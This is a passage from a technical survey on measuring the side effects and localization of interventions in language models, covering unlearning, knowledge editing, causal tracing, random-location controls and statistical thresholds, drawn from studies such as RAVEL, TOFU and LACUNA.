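Khorasani and colleagues compared the full version of HDMI with one that raised the score of the new verb without lowering that of the old one. Both had a selectivity of 0.81, but completeness was 0.94 for the full version and 0.74 for the other. The full version therefore had a larger effect on the target with the same side effects, so a combined score is hardly needed to compare them.

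An intervention can be highly reliable without being faithful, because it may have changed something in the activations that the probes detect but the rest of the model doesn't use. Canby and colleagues checked this by passing the altered activations on to BERT's output. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before the intervention, but its accuracy fell almost to zero for most strengths of AlterRep. Khorasani and colleagues measured HDMI only with probes. Selectivity also covers only the properties that have a trained probe, and each study had just one such property.

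### Cause and isolation

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the same two things from the model's answers. Their benchmark covers several attributes each of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test whether a feature of the activations carries a city's continent, they give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that feature with the value it takes when the model reads about Tokyo. If the feature carries the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". They also make the same replacement in a prompt about the language of Paris, where the answer should still be "French".

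Let $E$ be the original city, $E'$ the city that supplies the replacement, and $\hat{y}_B$ the model's answer about attribute $B$ after the swap. For a target attribute $A$ out of $n$ attributes,

$$\text{Cause} = P(\hat{y}_A = A_{E'}), \qquad \text{Iso} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} P(\hat{y}_B = B_E)$$

The cause score corresponds to completeness and the isolation score to selectivity. The overall score, Disentangle, is their unweighted average. An intervention that does nothing scores about 50% overall, with a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1, because Huang and colleagues generally keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.

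On Llama2-7B, the best method scored 60.1% on entities it hadn't seen in training. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, scored 48.6%, and swapping the entire activation vector scored 40.5%. The last two scores are below the score for leaving the model alone. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the city data, also reports that swapping the whole vector fails completely, since it can't change one attribute without changing the others.

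Isolation can give information about location that the target effect doesn't. When Huang and colleagues looked for where a model represents a city's country, they found features with a fairly high cause score from layer 8 onwards. The isolation score was about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. Someone using only the target effect could have chosen layer 8, where changing the country also changed many other facts about the city. The result shows where the model represents the country separately from those other facts, which isn't necessarily where it first retrieves the country.

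The isolation score also penalizes some changes that should follow from the intervention. If the model comes to treat Paris as a Japanese city, it should also place Paris in Asia, but that change lowers the score. Engineers using these measures should exclude any attribute that follows from the target.

### Trade-off curves

Nearly every intervention has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of neurons ablated, the length of a steering vector or the learning rate in unlearning. In RAVEL, this setting is the size of the feature. As Huang and colleagues enlarged the feature from about 1% to about half of the available dimensions, the cause score generally rose and the isolation score fell. Plotting damage against target effect over a range of strengths gives a trade-off curve, which shows the damage at any chosen level of effect.

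Here is an invented example with two unlearning methods. The figures are points of accuracy lost on near neighbours:

| Share of the forget set removed | Damage, method A | Damage, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 70% | 5 | 11 |
| 90% | 12 | 24 |

Suppose that A removes 90% of the forget set at its default settings and does 12 points of damage, while B removes 50% and does 5 points. B looks better in this comparison only because it removes less. At 50% removal, A does 2 points of damage and B does 5, and at 90% A does half as much damage as B.

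Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, ran into this problem with two real methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO also lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, but pushes less hard as that probability falls. At the original settings gradient ascent forgot more and NPO retained more, which left no clear winner. Wang and colleagues therefore made each unlearned model milder by mixing its weights with those of the original:

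$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

For Llama-2-7B, they looked for the largest $\alpha$ that kept 90% of the original performance on retained data. This matches the methods on damage and compares their effect on the target. The invented example uses the same idea in reverse, matching the methods on effect and comparing the damage.

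They measured performance by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. Of the five measures they tried, this one kept the ranking of models most stable when they attacked the models to recover the forgotten answers. The data came from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors:

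| Share of data to forget | Gradient ascent, retained data | Gradient ascent, forget set | NPO, retained data | NPO, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

High values are good for retained data and bad for the forget set. With 10% of the data to forget, NPO did better on both sets, although gradient ascent had looked better at forgetting before the adjustment. With 1% to forget, gradient ascent did better on both. The matching was loose in the 5% case, so some of the large gap in forgetting may come from the milder mixture used for gradient ascent.

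NPO's loss also included a retain term, which plain gradient ascent lacked. When Wang and colleagues added one to gradient ascent, its extraction strength on the forget set in the 10% case was 0.10, compared with 0.37 for NPO, and retention differed by no more than 0.001. Much of NPO's apparent advantage in that case may therefore have come from the retain term.

### Summarising a curve in one number

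Lee and colleagues use the same mixing technique to draw the whole curve. They vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 models per method, and report two summaries.

MU95 is the amount of forgetting when general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level. Lee and colleagues measure forgetting and general performance with two metrics from TOFU, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality rises as the model's behaviour on the forget set gets closer to that of a retrained model. Model utility combines several tests of what the model should still be able to do. If utility starts at 0.60, the threshold is 0.57. If forget quality is −16 in the mixture with a utility of 0.58 and −14 in the one with a utility of 0.56, interpolating gives an MU95 of −15.

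AUES is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, both based on extraction strength. Forget strength $f$ is one minus the extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength $r$ is the extraction strength on the retain set. Adding up the strips between neighbouring mixtures gives

$$\text{AUES} \approx \sum_i \frac{r_i + r_{i+1}}{2}\,(f_{i+1} - f_i)$$

If $r$ stays at 0.8 while $f$ rises from 0.2 to 1, the area is 0.64. If $r$ instead falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0, the area is 0.32.

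MU95 suits an engineer who knows how much damage is acceptable, but it depends on a single point on each curve. If two curves cross, their ranking can reverse at 90% or 98%. AUES uses the full range, including mixtures too damaged to use. The two summaries can disagree, as they did in one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons between a localization method and randomly chosen weights, so the curves are worth plotting as well.

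Mixing is limited too, because it shows the trade-off along only one path between the original model and the unlearned one, and the unlearning method might do better along another. For example, a half-strength mixture of the two sets of weights is a different model from one whose unlearning stopped halfway. Wang and colleagues prefer mixing because it changes performance smoothly and needs no further training, whereas small changes in training settings often had large and erratic effects.

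### How large a difference has to be

Two runs of the same intervention rarely give identical scores. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this version five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The cause score averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, and the isolation score averaged 0.736 with a standard deviation of 0.018.

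The average of the two scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so changes in one score must have nearly cancelled changes in the other. Runs with higher cause scores had lower isolation scores. Changing the seed mostly moved the intervention along its trade-off curve. Anyone who compared isolation scores from two runs could have mistaken this movement for a difference in side effects.

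If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and each intervention has $N$ runs, Chanin's formula for the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,2N-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with $2N - 2$ degrees of freedom. With a single run per intervention, $s$ has to come from other runs, and Chanin's five give a threshold of $3.93s$. For the cause score, this works out as follows:

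| Runs per intervention | Threshold | With $s = 0.019$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 s | 0.075 |
| 3 | 2.27 s | 0.043 |
| 5 | 1.46 s | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.94 s | 0.018 |

A real difference equal to the threshold would be detected only about half the time. With five runs per intervention, a real difference has to be about $2s$, or 0.038 here, to have an 80% chance of being detected. This matters most when an engineer finds no significant damage. The engineer should then also report how much damage the test could have missed, because a test with one run per intervention may miss a loss of several points.

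The runs should repeat every random step, including training. Chanin trained four variants of an autoencoder from three seeds each, and a different variant had the best cause score for each seed.

Neither repeating only the evaluation nor running a significance test on a single pair of curves can show how much a result depends on chance in training. Lee and colleagues test a difference in AUES by randomly swapping points between two methods' curves at each value of $\alpha$ and checking how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. But the points on a curve all come from mixing the same two models, so chance in training those models affects all of them. Lee and colleagues also repeated their main comparison with five seeds, which addresses this problem.

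The number of test questions also limits how precisely interventions can be compared. If a model answers 80% of 100 near-neighbour questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is 4 percentage points. Using the same questions for every intervention removes much of this error from the comparison.

### Tuning each method separately

Giving every method the same settings is usually unfair. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best weight for the retain term was 2 for gradient ascent with ordinary retain training, 10 for a version that keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones, and 20 for NPO. Any shared value would have put at least two of these methods at a disadvantage. After Wang and colleagues tuned them, the gradient ascent variants with a retain term became competitive, although earlier papers had often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants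 as ineffective.

The engineer should try about the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using questions left out of the final comparison. Otherwise the method with the most settings has the most chances to get a lucky score. Khorasani and colleagues tuned on one part of their data and reported results on another.

The same applies when the method stays fixed and only the location changes. If the activations in one layer are ten times as large as in another, adding the same vector to both causes a much larger relative change in the layer with smaller activations. An engineer who tunes the strength for the suspected layer and reuses it in other layers may find more damage there only because the strength was wrong for them.

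## Comparing the suspected location with other locations

Suppose an engineer removes a model's knowledge of an athlete's sport by changing one set of neurons, and accuracy on near neighbours falls by 5 points. To learn anything about the location from that loss, the engineer has to try the same intervention at control locations, which are random or alternative locations of the same size. If accuracy falls by about 5 points there too, the damage probably comes from the kind of intervention and not from a badly chosen location.

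### Setting up the comparison

The control takes five steps:

1. Count the components in the suspected location, by type and by layer.
2. Draw random sets with the same make-up from the rest of the model.
3. Apply the same intervention to every set, with the same objective and data, and tune the strength for each set with the same number of trials.
4. Compare the damage at equal effect on the target.
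5. If the true location is known, run the same intervention there too.

The random sets used as controls should match the claim being tested. If the claim is that certain neurons in layer 12 store the athlete's sport, the controls should be other neurons in layer 12, and if the claim is that layer 12 stores it, the controls should be other layers. An engineer who tests the first claim against neurons from all over the model can't tell whether a difference comes from the neurons themselves or from the layers they are in.

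The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ out of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the suspected location, then a location that is nothing special would rank that high with probability

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

With 5 random sets, $p$ can't fall below 0.17 even if the suspected location beats them all. It takes 19 sets to reach 0.05.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, show why the control is needed. They searched Mistral-7B for the circuit behind arithmetic and picked out 800 critical components, each a single weight matrix. They fine-tuned only those components on arithmetic while trying to preserve accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices worked about as well. Chen and colleagues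 suggest that the benefit may have come from having fewer weights to optimise.

In unlearning, they found small gaps in favour of the circuit. When they removed biology knowledge, the error rate on the target questions was 73.6% with the circuit and 71.6% with random components, and accuracy on OpenBookQA was 45.7% and 44.1%. When they removed induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the gaps were below 1 point on both measures. They attribute this to circuits moving during training, especially their attention heads, so that a circuit found beforehand is soon out of date. When they instead chose components from the circuit that existed after an ordinary fine-tuning run, arithmetic accuracy improved substantially. A suspected location can therefore do no better than random ones because the researcher located the mechanism at the wrong time.

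Running the intervention at the true location checks whether the test can distinguish it from random locations. If the true location does no better than random ones, a suspected location that also does no better may still be right. Researchers usually know the true location only if they put the knowledge there themselves.

### Causal tracing

A common way to find a suspected location for a fact is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used to choose where ROME writes. It compares three runs of the model:

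1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the model reads the noisy input again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

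The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the restored activation brings "Seattle" back to 0.37, the effect is $0.369 / 0.922 = 0.40$. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, and the high values show which activations carry the information. One layer's MLP output contributes little alone, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. If they restore five layers at a time, a high value at layer 10 means the information is somewhere in layers 8 to 12.

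Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose where to edit. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and recorded the largest effect in each layer. For many facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. They then replaced each fact with a false one at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

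If it helps to edit a fact where it is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success for ROME, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

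The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because much of the variance probably comes from ROME's failures in layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested, which also left little variance for tracing to explain. With single-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained only 75.6% of the variance, so tracing could have explained more, but it still added just 0.2 points.

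Tracing also added little for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, raising the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. When Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise, the correlations with edit success were again near zero.

### Tracing and damage to neighbours

An appendix to the same paper has a more direct test of whether location predicts side effects. Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions with a neighbourhood score in place of edit success. Let $p$ be the probability of the new, false answer for a neighbouring subject before the edit, and $p^*$ the probability after it. The score is

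$$1 - \frac{|p^* - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

where the denominator is the largest change possible from $p$. If an edit moves Pierre Curie to medicine and the probability of "medicine" for another physicist rises from 0.10 to 0.28, the score is $1 - 0.18/0.90 = 0.8$. A score of 1 means no change.

The table gives the share of variance that each regression explained when the goal was to write in a false fact:

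| Outcome | Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Edit success | MEMIT, over five layers | 67.7% | 2.4% | 67.8% |
| Edit success | Fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Neighbourhood score | ROME | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Neighbourhood score | MEMIT, over five layers | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Neighbourhood score | Fine-tuning one layer | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

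Neither the layer nor the tracing effect predicted how much an edit would disturb neighbouring subjects. The same was true when Hase and colleagues erased facts, which is closer to unlearning. In that case, layer and tracing effect together explained at most 5.9% of the variance, and tracing contributed at most 0.9 percentage points of that. Tracing never added more than 2 percentage points in any of their 20 combinations of task and method. Damage to neighbouring subjects after one of these edits was therefore almost no evidence of whether the fact had been traced to the edited layer.

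Several features of the test may have hidden a relationship. The score measures only the probability of the false answer, so it misses an edit that makes the model call another physicist a chemist. Hase and colleagues tuned each method at layer 6 and used the same settings at the other layers. Most of the variance in the score may also come from some facts having more easily disturbed neighbours than others. If so, a low percentage doesn't rule out a modest average difference between layers.

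For a second measure of side effects, Hase and colleagues had the original model describe each subject and checked how well the edited model predicted those descriptions. A large loss would mean, for example, that editing an island's location had also turned it into a university campus. Later layers generally did better on this measure, whereas the trend for the other scores was mostly the opposite. The layer that looks right can therefore depend on which side effect the researcher measures.

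Causal tracing is also a noisy guide to single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is, using three wordings, and found the peak at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. Noise of this size would weaken any correlation with edit success or damage, even if the true storage site mattered a lot. Averages over many facts are steadier. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) averaged over facts in two ordinary models and two that generate text by filling in masked words. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Edits to the two masked models also worked best in about that region, but the best layers didn't exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them.

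Other follow-up studies have had mixed results. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Scores for leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged were nearly equal, at 96.8 and 96.4, but the traced layers did slightly worse on a finer-grained version of that test, at 17.4 against 19.8.

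Hase and colleagues think that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. On this hypothesis, many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. Tracing may then correctly identify where the model carries a fact without helping to decide where to change it.

Tracing also can't show whether a layer stores a fact or only passes it along. *Where Identity Lives* tests this by fine-tuning a copy of a model to know people the original has never seen, then transplanting some of the copy's weights into the original. If the transplanted layers store the knowledge, the original should acquire it. Transplanting only MLP weights achieved about 80% of the effect of transplanting MLP and attention weights together, and transplanting only attention weights achieved 58%.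 These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two kinds of weight must hold partly overlapping information. The gain per layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, close to the tracing peak at layers 7 to 12 for questions about a photo.

### Probed heads against random heads

Unlike Hase and colleagues, Wang and Veitch started from a location that seemed to pass the random control. They used Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Their suspected location was the 16 attention heads whose probes most accurately distinguished true answers from false ones.

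The first edit was a heuristic one. They steered the output $o_h$ of each chosen head $h$ by the difference between its average activations on true and false answers:

$$o_h \rightarrow o_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h u_h$$

Here $u_h$ is the direction of the difference, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The main side effect of concern was a loss of informativeness, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Wang and Veitch therefore multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score. They ran the edit on the 16 probed heads and on 16 random sets of 16 heads, at a range of strengths. Editing the probed heads gave far higher scores ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$) and a better trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness. Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

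The evidence for the localization claim is weaker than it looks because the probes and the edit rely on the same statistics. A head where true and false answers look alike will get both a low probe score and a noisy, ineffective direction $u_h$. The heuristic would then fail at that head even if another edit could succeed there.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They replaced the fixed direction and strength with learned ones:

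$$o_h \rightarrow o_h + (a \cdot o)\, b_h$$

The vector $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $b_h$ is the direction added to head $h$, and $a$ determines the strength of the addition for each input. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin over the original model. Learning rates were higher for smaller numbers of heads to make the comparison fair.

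With learned edits, training only the probed heads worked about as well as training all the heads. Training random heads also worked about as well, and many of these were the same sets that had done badly before. The balance of truthfulness and informativeness was similar too, so neither the target effect nor this side effect distinguished the suspected location from the others. The probed heads did only slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probability the model assigns to prepared answers rather than by what it writes.

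Sixteen heads might give the optimiser enough freedom that any set would work, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them did as well as training the whole model, though none of the five had an accurate probe. This rules out a unique location for controlling truthfulness, but it doesn't show that location is irrelevant, because the other 19 heads did worse. The single-head edit also isn't entirely local, because only $b_h$ is restricted to the chosen head, while the strength $a \cdot o$ can depend on every head in the layer.

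The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but the same random heads looked like the wrong place to edit under a weak edit and the right place under a strong one. An engineer who uses only a heuristic edit may therefore be measuring how well the heuristic suits each location. Repeating the control with a learned edit would show whether the difference between locations remains.

### Knowledge put in a known place

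In both experiments the suspected location could have been wrong. Lee and colleagues removed that doubt by deciding where the knowledge would go. Their unit of storage was the value vector, the fixed vector that one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. With $m_i$ for the neuron's activation and $v_i$ for its value vector, the output of the MLP is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

They used TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set. First they trained all the weights of a model on the retain set. Then they picked 10% of the value vectors at random across the model and trained only those vectors on the forget set. Finally they made the model unlearn the forget set twice, once by changing the same value vectors and once by changing an equally large random set from the rest.

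They ran this on two models with four unlearning objectives: a weighted form of gradient ascent (WGA), NPO, DPO (which rewards answers like "I don't know") and RMU (which pushes the activations for forgotten questions towards a random direction). The table gives the average AUES over five seeds, where a higher value means a better trade-off between forgetting and retention:

| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, true | OLMo-2-7B, random | OLMo-2-7B, true |
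|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. All the p-values were above 0.3, and the same held for MU95, the amount of forgetting at a fixed loss of utility. The experiment would have detected a large advantage but could have missed a small one. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.018 for WGA on Llama, so a true difference of 0.02 there would probably not have been significant.

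Existing localization methods did no better than random selection. On models trained in the ordinary way, Lee and colleagues used three of these methods to choose 10% of the value vectors, then unlearned with NPO. Random vectors beat all three on both measures and both models. On OLMo, the random vectors had an AUES of 0.582, against 0.508 to 0.542 for the localized ones. They also tested WAGLE in its original form, which selects 80% of the individual weights, and it scored 0.532 against 0.536 for a random 80%. This control is weak because any two sets of 80% of the weights must share at least 60% of all the weights.

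A look at the algebra suggests why random vectors work so well. Learning the forget set changed each target vector by some amount $\Delta v_i$. To undo the effect, the optimiser can change vectors in the random set $R$ so that, on questions from the forget set,

$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j\, \Delta v'_j \approx - \sum_{i \in T} m_i\, \Delta v_i$$

where $T$ is the target set. The MLP's output is then about the same as if the facts had never been learned, although every target vector is unchanged. Lee and colleagues showed that something like this is possible. They trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the version that had never seen the forget set, and random vectors could reproduce these outputs about as closely as the target vectors could.

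Unlearning of this kind would suppress the facts. They would still be in the target vectors, but a second change would cancel their effect. Lee and colleagues did not test how easily the model relearns the facts.

Both the random vectors and the target vectors in this experiment came from every layer of the model. *Where Identity Lives* compared whole layers at different depths, and the choice of layer made a large difference to retention. Both results could hold if depth matters much more than the choice of neurons within a layer.

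### Localization precision

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) also put knowledge in known places, but viewed localization more favourably. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalization weights and the last two layers. Text about a person could update only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text updated everything. Three groups made up the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details to be forgotten were in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

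This allowed Boglioni and colleagues to measure localization precision, or how well an unlearning method concentrates its changes on the weights that hold the target knowledge. They scored each weight by how strongly the method had changed it, or by how far the method had reversed the change made to it during training. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from outside them. A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable one for each method.

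They compared three existing methods with an oracle, which they allowed to change only the weights of the forget groups. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change any weight. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. AlphaEdit edits MLP layers chosen on the basis of earlier causal tracing, and tries to keep its changes from affecting other facts. These are the results for email addresses on the smaller model:

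| Method | Localization precision | Forget set recalled | Retain set recalled | Average change on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +1.0 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −2.9 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −9.0 points |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.3 points |

Recall here is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The oracle caused the most forgetting, and unlike SimNPO it reduced general ability only slightly. Its precision is high by design, because it could not change the other weights. Scores on three of the four benchmarks move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions each, so differences of a few points in the last column may be due to chance.

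AlphaEdit preserved general ability best, so an engineer who looked only at the last column would choose it. But it also forgot least, and it damaged the retain set about as much as the forget set. When Boglioni and colleagues tried stronger settings, performance on both sets fell almost equally. The good benchmark result came from an edit that was too weak and didn't distinguish the people to forget from the people to keep.

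MemFlex shows that an imprecise method can appear to have as few side effects as the oracle. On the larger model, both reduced recall of the forgotten email addresses to 1.6%, kept recall of the retain set at 100%, and had identical changes on all four benchmarks, although localization precision was 0.500 for MemFlex and 0.911 for the oracle. Recall and the general benchmarks missed damage that appeared in another measure of the retain set, the probability of the full correct answer, which was 99.9% for the oracle and rounded to 0.0% for MemFlex.

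Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details would resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details, asked it about 100 forgotten people up to 200 times each, and counted how many people had any details leaked. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, SimNPO fewer, and the oracle fewest. AlphaEdit's leaks are unsurprising because it had forgotten so little in the first place. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted as well as the oracle, although its precision was barely above chance. MemFlex also leaked nothing in one case, phone numbers on the larger model. A method could therefore pass this test without precise targeting.

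The low precision scores are partly due to how LACUNA stores knowledge. Because the chosen weights are scattered at random, about 15% of any eligible layer or neuron belongs to the forget groups, so a method that selects whole components can't do much better than chance. In an ordinary model, training could concentrate a fact in certain layers or neurons, and the same method might find them. A score of 0.500 shows that the method missed LACUNA's hidden weights, but not that it would miss the mechanism in a normally trained model.

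### Why the two experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from unlearning at the true location, and Boglioni and colleagues saw a considerable one. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the target knowledge | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of individual weights, in attention and MLP layers |
| Location of the retained knowledge | All weights | A separate 15% of weights for the retained people |
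| Comparison for the true location | Random value vectors, equal in number | Existing methods that choose their own weights |
| Unlearning objective | The same at both locations | Different for the oracle and the other methods |
| Strength | The whole trade-off curve | One tuned setting per method |
| Test for hidden knowledge | Extraction strength only | Further fine-tuning, then repeated questions |

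Differences in where the knowledge was stored could explain some of the disagreement. LACUNA stores information about the people to forget and the people to keep in separate weights, so an oracle that changes only the forget weights can't overwrite the retained information. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights, including those that later received the forget set. Unlearning in the target vectors could therefore damage retained knowledge too, which would reduce the advantage of targeting the right location.

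The difference in objectives is a more serious problem. The oracle used Gradient Difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, while SimNPO used its own loss and could change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues never applied the oracle's objective to a random set of weights, either in the main experiments or in the appendix. The appendix compares Gradient Difference with plain gradient ascent, but only to tune the oracle. It also includes an unmasked model to help score the weight changes.

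The oracle's advantage might therefore come from its location, its objective, or changing only 15% of the weights. The last explanation is plausible because a random restriction helped about as much as an informed one in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. LACUNA has a true location but no matched control, so its comparison can't show how much the location contributed.

The resurfacing test is the part of LACUNA that Lee and colleagues' results don't contradict. If random value vectors cancel the stored facts instead of erasing them, the two locations could have equal trade-off curves and still differ in how easily the facts return. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives some support for this. It confined unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training so that they could be removed afterwards. Fine-tuning then took 350 steps to bring the knowledge back to the level of an unfiltered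 model, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model unlearned with RMU after ordinary training reached that level within 50 steps. This comparison also lacks a matched random location, and the models differ in how they were trained as well as in how the knowledge was removed.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related proposal for models whose true storage sites are unknown. It estimates which weights are critical for the forget set and which for the retain set, and predicts that unlearning will withstand relearning better if it mainly changes the first group and spares the second. The total size of the change is a poor predictor, because a large change may mostly affect weights that the retain set needs. The measure depends on the estimates of critical weights, however, and Lee and colleagues found that choosing weights by similar estimates worked no better than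 chance.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on LACUNA's models. An engineer could apply Gradient Difference to the forget groups' weights and to 19 random sets of the same size drawn from the other weights, tune each separately, and match them on forgetting before comparing the damage and running the same resurfacing test. If editing the random sets did more damage, that would support using side effects as evidence about location. If it did equally little damage but more of the forgotten knowledge resurfaced, low damage would not show that the engineer had found the right weights, and only the resurfacing test would distinguish them from the random sets.

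## Damage to knowledge that shares structure with the target

An intervention in exactly the right place can still damage knowledge entangled with the target. This happens even in linear regression, which is too simple to have a wrong place to intervene.

### One step of gradient ascent

A linear model predicts $\theta \cdot x$ for an input with feature vector $x$. To make it forget a training example $(x_f, y_f)$, the engineer takes a step that increases the squared error on that example. If $r_f = \theta \cdot x_f - y_f$ is the current error, the gradient of the squared error is $2 r_f x_f$, and a step of size $\eta$ gives

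$$\theta' = \theta + 2\eta\, r_f\, x_f$$

The prediction for any other example $x_q$ then changes by

$$\theta' \cdot x_q - \theta \cdot x_q = 2\eta\, r_f\, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle$$

If $x_q$ and $x_f$ both have length one, their inner product $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $r_f = 0.5$, the prediction for the forgotten example moves by 0.1. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.9, such as another basketball player, moves by 0.09, and a distant example with a cosine of 0.1, such as a chemist, moves by 0.01.

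Each further step multiplies the error on the forgotten example by $1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2$. All the changes therefore grow exponentially, but the change for the neighbour is always nine times the change for the distant example.

Dolgova and Stich turn this into a proposition about damage relative to a retrained model. They assume that the data follow a linear rule plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and that there are more examples than features. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds that of the retrained model by

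$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2 \, c\, \sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c = \left(\frac{(1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f \rVert^2}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the last term is negligible in a large dataset. Since the inner product is squared, a cosine of 0.9 leads to 81 times as much excess error as a cosine of 0.1.

### What a retain set can't repair

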